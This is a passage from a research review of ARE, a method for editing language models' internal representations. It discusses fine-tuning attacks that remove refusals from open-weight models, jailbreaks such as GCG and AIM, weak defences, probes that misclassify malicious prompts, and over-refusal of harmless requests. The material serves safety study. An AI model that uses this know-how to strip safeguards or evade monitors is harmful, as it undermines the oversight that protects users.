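A larger model is unlikely to be safe merely because of its size. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, one attack scored 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version. They used a different attack from ARE, so these results don't resolve the problem with ARE's duplicated table.

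Results against weak attackers are sometimes better. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned this way still left the score at 0.82 or higher. Defences like these might protect against careless changes or someone with very little harmful data, but they won't stop a person who is prepared to try a few dozen configurations.

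Developers could at least measure the problem before release, but few do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were running rigorous safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Policy papers from 2026 are no more optimistic about the tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in safeguards for open models as early-stage and technically demanding. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) warns that "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has tended to hide it instead. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. The framework describes newer proposals for mathematically verifiable limits on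 a model's behaviour as promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them at frontier scale.

The most encouraging approach is to filter dangerous material out of the text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. An edit like ARE can stop such a model from refusing, but it can't supply knowledge the model never had. Casper and colleagues report that filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

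Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, so it does little to protect refusal itself. It also can't control what a user gives the model later. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper.

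## Truthfulness, side effects and the discriminator's reliability: evidence from 2024 to 2026

Refusal may be unusually easy to change, so success with it doesn't show that ARE is a general editing method. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments on truthfulness. They changed only the training data, to test whether the same method works for another concept.

### Truthfulness as a second concept

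For training, Zhang and colleagues took 500 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of requests on many subjects, and split them in half. They used one half unchanged as the anti-target inputs. They added "Please give a truthful answer" to each instruction in the other half, or "Please give an untruthful answer" for the reverse edit.

They tested the edited models on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions each offer about five answers, only one of them true. Researchers often score this test by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the answers. Zhang and colleagues instead labeled the answers with letters, shuffled them and had the model pick one in its reply, which they consider closer to real use. These were the percentages of correct answers:

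| Condition | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.60 | 22.60 |
| Unedited model | 30.35 | 40.51 |
| Prompt asks for a truthful answer | 34.27 | 46.02 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 36.84 | 45.17 |
| ARE, towards truthfulness | 52.14 | 60.10 |
| Prompt asks for an untruthful answer | 25.95 | 40.26 |
| ARE, away from truthfulness | 11.75 | 22.03 |

Inference-Time Intervention is a steering method from 2023. It trains a small classifier on each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) and shifts the output of the most informative heads while the model answers. ARE moved both models much further than this method or a simple instruction did. With 817 questions, chance could explain a difference of only three or four points.

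ARE also overshot its training target. The unedited Llama-2 scored 34.27% with the truthful instruction attached, so an edit that exactly matched the instruction's effect should have scored roughly the same. The ARE-edited model scored 52.14%. Zhang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the method works well. A likely cause is the generator's loss, which rewards higher discriminator confidence on every prompt, including those that already carry the instruction. Training can therefore push hidden states beyond any that the instruction produces. This may raise the score, but it also makes side effects harder to predict, because the edited model may use states that the original never reached.

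After the reverse edit, Llama-2 scored 11.75%, or 96 correct answers, about half the roughly 185 expected from guessing. If the model answered every question, it must have favoured the false answers. It may have identified the true answers and chosen others, or it may have come to prefer the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA supplies as wrong options. Either would be a change in truthfulness rather than general confusion.

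Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been unusable rather than false. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues mention that models may decline to answer. Every model score they report matches a whole number of correct answers out of 817 to within 0.01 percentage points, so they apparently counted questions without a usable answer as wrong. They don't report how many replies were unusable, but a model that gave no usable answer to 392 questions and guessed on the other 425 would also get about 96 right. Mistral's 22.03%, or 180 correct answers, is no different from guessing, so the reverse edit may have damaged that model's ability to answer without making it favour falsehoods.

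Zhang and colleagues first reported Mistral's score after the truthful edit as 52.14%, the same as Llama-2's, and changed it to 60.10% in the final version without explanation. The first figure was presumably a copying error. On the NeurIPS checklist, they say they repeated their experiments and found little variation, but they report no results from repeated runs in their experiments section.

There is therefore some evidence that the method generalises, but it covers only two concepts. They are quite different, and the same settings changed each in both directions. However, Zou and colleagues had already located both in hidden states, which makes them favourable cases. The paper uses anger as its own example but reports no measurements for it.

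### What a TruthfulQA score can hide

Zhang and colleagues say their edited model reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on TruthfulQA. However, they changed the scoring and compared ARE with only two alternatives. They left out RepE's contrast vector, which came closest to ARE in the refusal experiments. Zou and colleagues had reported 47.9% for the contrast vector on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, but they scored it differently, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how large ARE's lead is.

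The test is also narrower than the claim about "hallucinations", the term Zhang and colleagues use for inaccurate or invented output. It checks whether a model can pick a true answer from a list that includes common misconceptions. A model could do this well and still invent a court case or a reference when writing freely. Zhang and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy in free text.

Even a badly damaged model can score well on truthfulness. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 40.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the false answers are tempting. The paper's recommended edit raised this to 53.1%. A cruder version, which changed far more of the model, scored higher still at 57.95%, but its accuracy fell to zero on all three of the paper's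 tests of common sense, coding and mathematics.

Damage of this kind can't explain ARE's gains. With about five options, a model that answers at random scores 22.60%, so breaking the model would have lowered its score. But the example shows why a truthfulness test should be run alongside other tests. Sun and colleagues used a second truthfulness test, Expert-FACTOR, and their recommended edit raised the score on it from 41.5% to 54.2%. Zhang and colleagues used only TruthfulQA.

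### Repetition, the one side effect measured

Zhang and colleagues measured side effects only on the style of the text. They counted repeated 4-grams, or runs of four words. If a text contains 100 such runs and 92 are distinct, its repetition rate is 8%. On Llama-2-7B, the rate was 7.53% for ARE, compared with 15.78% for HEDA, 22.92% for the contrast vector and 23.60% for Shadow Alignment. The rate was 4.01% for the unedited model and 1.10% for human writing.

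A second measure, Self-BLEU, scores how similar parts of a text are to one another. ARE scored 0.078, compared with 0.035 for the unedited model and between 0.117 and 0.503 for the three competing methods. Every method except the contrast vector (6.88%) repeated few whole sentences, and Shadow Alignment did marginally better than ARE, with 0.06% against 0.07%.

ARE therefore damaged style less than the other edits did, but its text was still nearly twice as repetitive as the original model's. The comparison with the original is uncertain because the test prompts include harmful requests, which the unedited model would normally refuse, and a short refusal has less room for repetition than a page of instructions.

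All of these measurements come from models with refusal removed, so they don't cover the edits that strengthened refusal or changed truthfulness. They also don't measure how good an answer is. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the ARE-edited model's explanation of how to cheat in an exam is fluent and varied but poor advice on cheating, since its first two steps are to review the course material and find a study partner.

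Zhang and colleagues report no test of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding after any edit. They also do not count mistaken refusals, so the claim that ARE leaves baseline performance intact has almost no direct support. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that models may store more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Editing one can then disturb others and reduce the model's abilities or coherence.

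### What a fuller test looks like

*Steer2Edit* gives an idea of how large these costs can be. Sun and colleagues start with a steering vector v, the difference between average internal activity when the model shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. Instead of adding v during each answer, they use it to decide which attention heads and individual neurons to change. For a component with weights W and average input μ, they compute

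g = cos(v, Wμ)

This is close to 1 if the component usually pushes the model towards the behaviour, close to −1 if it pushes the other way, and close to 0 if it does neither. The strength of the edit is then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the size of the edits and the number of components edited. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, for example, a component with g = 0.5 gets an edit of strength 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.15 gets none. The change to W is λ times a matrix that shifts the component's output only along v. The procedure needs no gradient training and can leave most components unchanged.

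Sun and colleagues measured safety as the average refusal rate under two automated jailbreaks, GCG and the stronger ADV-LLM. They measured utility as average accuracy on the tests of common sense, coding and mathematics. These are their results in per cent:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
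| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |

One Llama model lost about a fifth of its utility and the other almost a third, while the Qwen model lost almost nothing. The smaller Llama model also refused more harmless requests, with its refusal rate rising from 60.1% to 66.4% on about 1,000 safe prompts chosen because they look borderline. Ordinary steering did worse, reaching only 60.5% safety at a similar rate of mistaken refusals (65.8%).

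These results don't show that ARE has the same side effects, because the methods differ. The safety scores aren't directly comparable either. Before any edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 70.0% of the GCG prompts in Sun and colleagues' tests but 51.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the attacks or the grading must have differed. But ARE's defence looked best on this same model, which lost a fifth of its measured ability even under a method designed to limit side effects. ARE has no term to protect other behaviour, so it would be surprising if it had no side effects.

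### Whether the discriminator learns the concept

ARE also depends on its discriminator learning the intended concept. Zeming Wei, one of ARE's creators, later co-wrote *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which shows how easily a similar classifier can learn something else. The paper examines probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states) that are meant to detect malicious prompts. It cites ARE among the work that uses such classifiers, although ARE uses its classifier mainly to edit a model.

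They trained a standard linear classifier on the last token's hidden state from the final layer to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and a set of malicious prompts called BeaverTailsEval, reached 99.5%. But it detected only 41.7% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. With a different malicious training set, these figures fell to 15.2% and 7.5%.

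Wang and colleagues then tested what the classifiers had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A classifier trained on Alpaca and AdvBench still labeled most of these harmless prompts malicious, with an accuracy of 20.6%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy returned to 96.0%. The classifiers also mislabeled as malicious 40% to 80% of safe prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

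The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that calls any unfamiliar text benign would show the same recovery. Such a classifier would also miss malicious prompts from new sources, as these did. On either explanation, the classifiers haven't learned to recognise harm. The information they needed was available, though, since Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.8% of AdvBench correctly when Wang and colleagues asked it whether the prompts were safe.

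Using a small neural network as the discriminator, as ARE does, doesn't avoid the problem, because a network with 100 hidden units also failed on the altered prompts. Changing the layer didn't help either, since classifiers reading the first, middle or last layer all scored below 50% on AdvBench. ARE's training data also resemble those of the classifiers, since its refusal experiments used one collection of normal and malicious prompts.

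Wang and colleagues did not test ARE, so their results identify a risk but don't show that ARE fails. They trained each classifier once, on a frozen model, whereas ARE retrains its discriminator, which may shift it from detecting phrasing towards detecting something closer to harm. ARE also doesn't need a perfect detector, because what matters is how the edited model behaves.

The reply is reasonable but untested, and Elazar and Goldberg showed that a discriminator can stop detecting a difference that is still there. A practical test is to ask a model with strengthened refusal about killing Python processes. If ARE's discriminator had learned to detect alarming words, the model should start refusing such questions.

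More recent work suggests that probes are weak partly because of how researchers train and read them. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 datasets and three newer open models, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Before reading the hidden state, they added a short instruction telling the model to classify the prompt. They measured the result with AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. Guessing would score 50%.

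The instruction raised average AUC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91. Even the initial 81 is much higher than the 29.0% that Wang and colleagues found for the same model and dataset. Training on many sources probably helped, but the two measures aren't directly comparable because AUC doesn't penalise a probe for a badly placed threshold.

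The instruction worked almost as well with the categories "A" and "B" (a gain of 3.6 points on Llama) as with "malicious" and "benign" (3.8 points). David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. The lesson for ARE is to train the discriminator on several datasets and test it on one it has never seen. This doesn't address attackers who disguise a model's hidden states to evade a monitor.

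### Comparison with preference training

Even a reliable discriminator would be of limited use if ordinary training on answers worked better. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, with three methods that steer hidden states. Each method used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and the paper averaged results over three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

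They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples, as a developer might when adapting a model to a new task, without repeating the safety training. The first two columns of figures show the success rate (%) of AIM, a handwritten role-play jailbreak. The last column shows the rate of mistaken refusals (%) before the harmless fine-tuning.

| Method | AIM success before | AIM success after | Mistaken refusals before |
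|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety method | 41.1 | 73.5 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 43.6 | 27.7 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7 | 73.9 | 21.7 |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 | 73.5 | 20.3 |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8 | 60.2 | 28.1 |

DPO was the safest method before and after harmless fine-tuning, but it lost much of its advantage. The fine-tuning also weakened the models without added safety training, so the increase from 2.7% to 43.6% isn't specific to DPO. Against a second jailbreak, which tells the model not to refuse, DPO's figure rose less, from 1.7% to 14.9%. Guan and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

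Probe-based steering trains a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers, then pushes hidden states in the direction the classifier finds. It changed almost nothing, and Zou and colleagues' most accurate classifier for "utility" had failed in the same way. This failure is relevant to ARE, but ARE may avoid it because it trains the model's weights through the discriminator rather than simply adding a fixed direction. Its refusal and truthfulness results show that it can change behaviour substantially.

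Guan and colleagues did not test ARE, which shares features with both kinds of method they compared. It learns from hidden states, as the steering methods do, but stores the change in the weights with LoRA, as their version of DPO does. The poor steering results are therefore weak evidence about how strong ARE would be. DPO's losses are a better reason for concern because later fine-tuning could overwrite ARE's changes in the same way, but only a direct test could show whether it does.

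DPO improved steadily with more examples, but flow-based steering matched or beat it in some tests with small, carefully filtered training sets. ARE needs only a few hundred prompts and no example answers, so it may be most useful where good safety data are scarce. A fair test would be to train ARE and DPO on equally small datasets, then measure jailbreaks, mistaken refusals and general ability before and after fine-tuning on harmless data.
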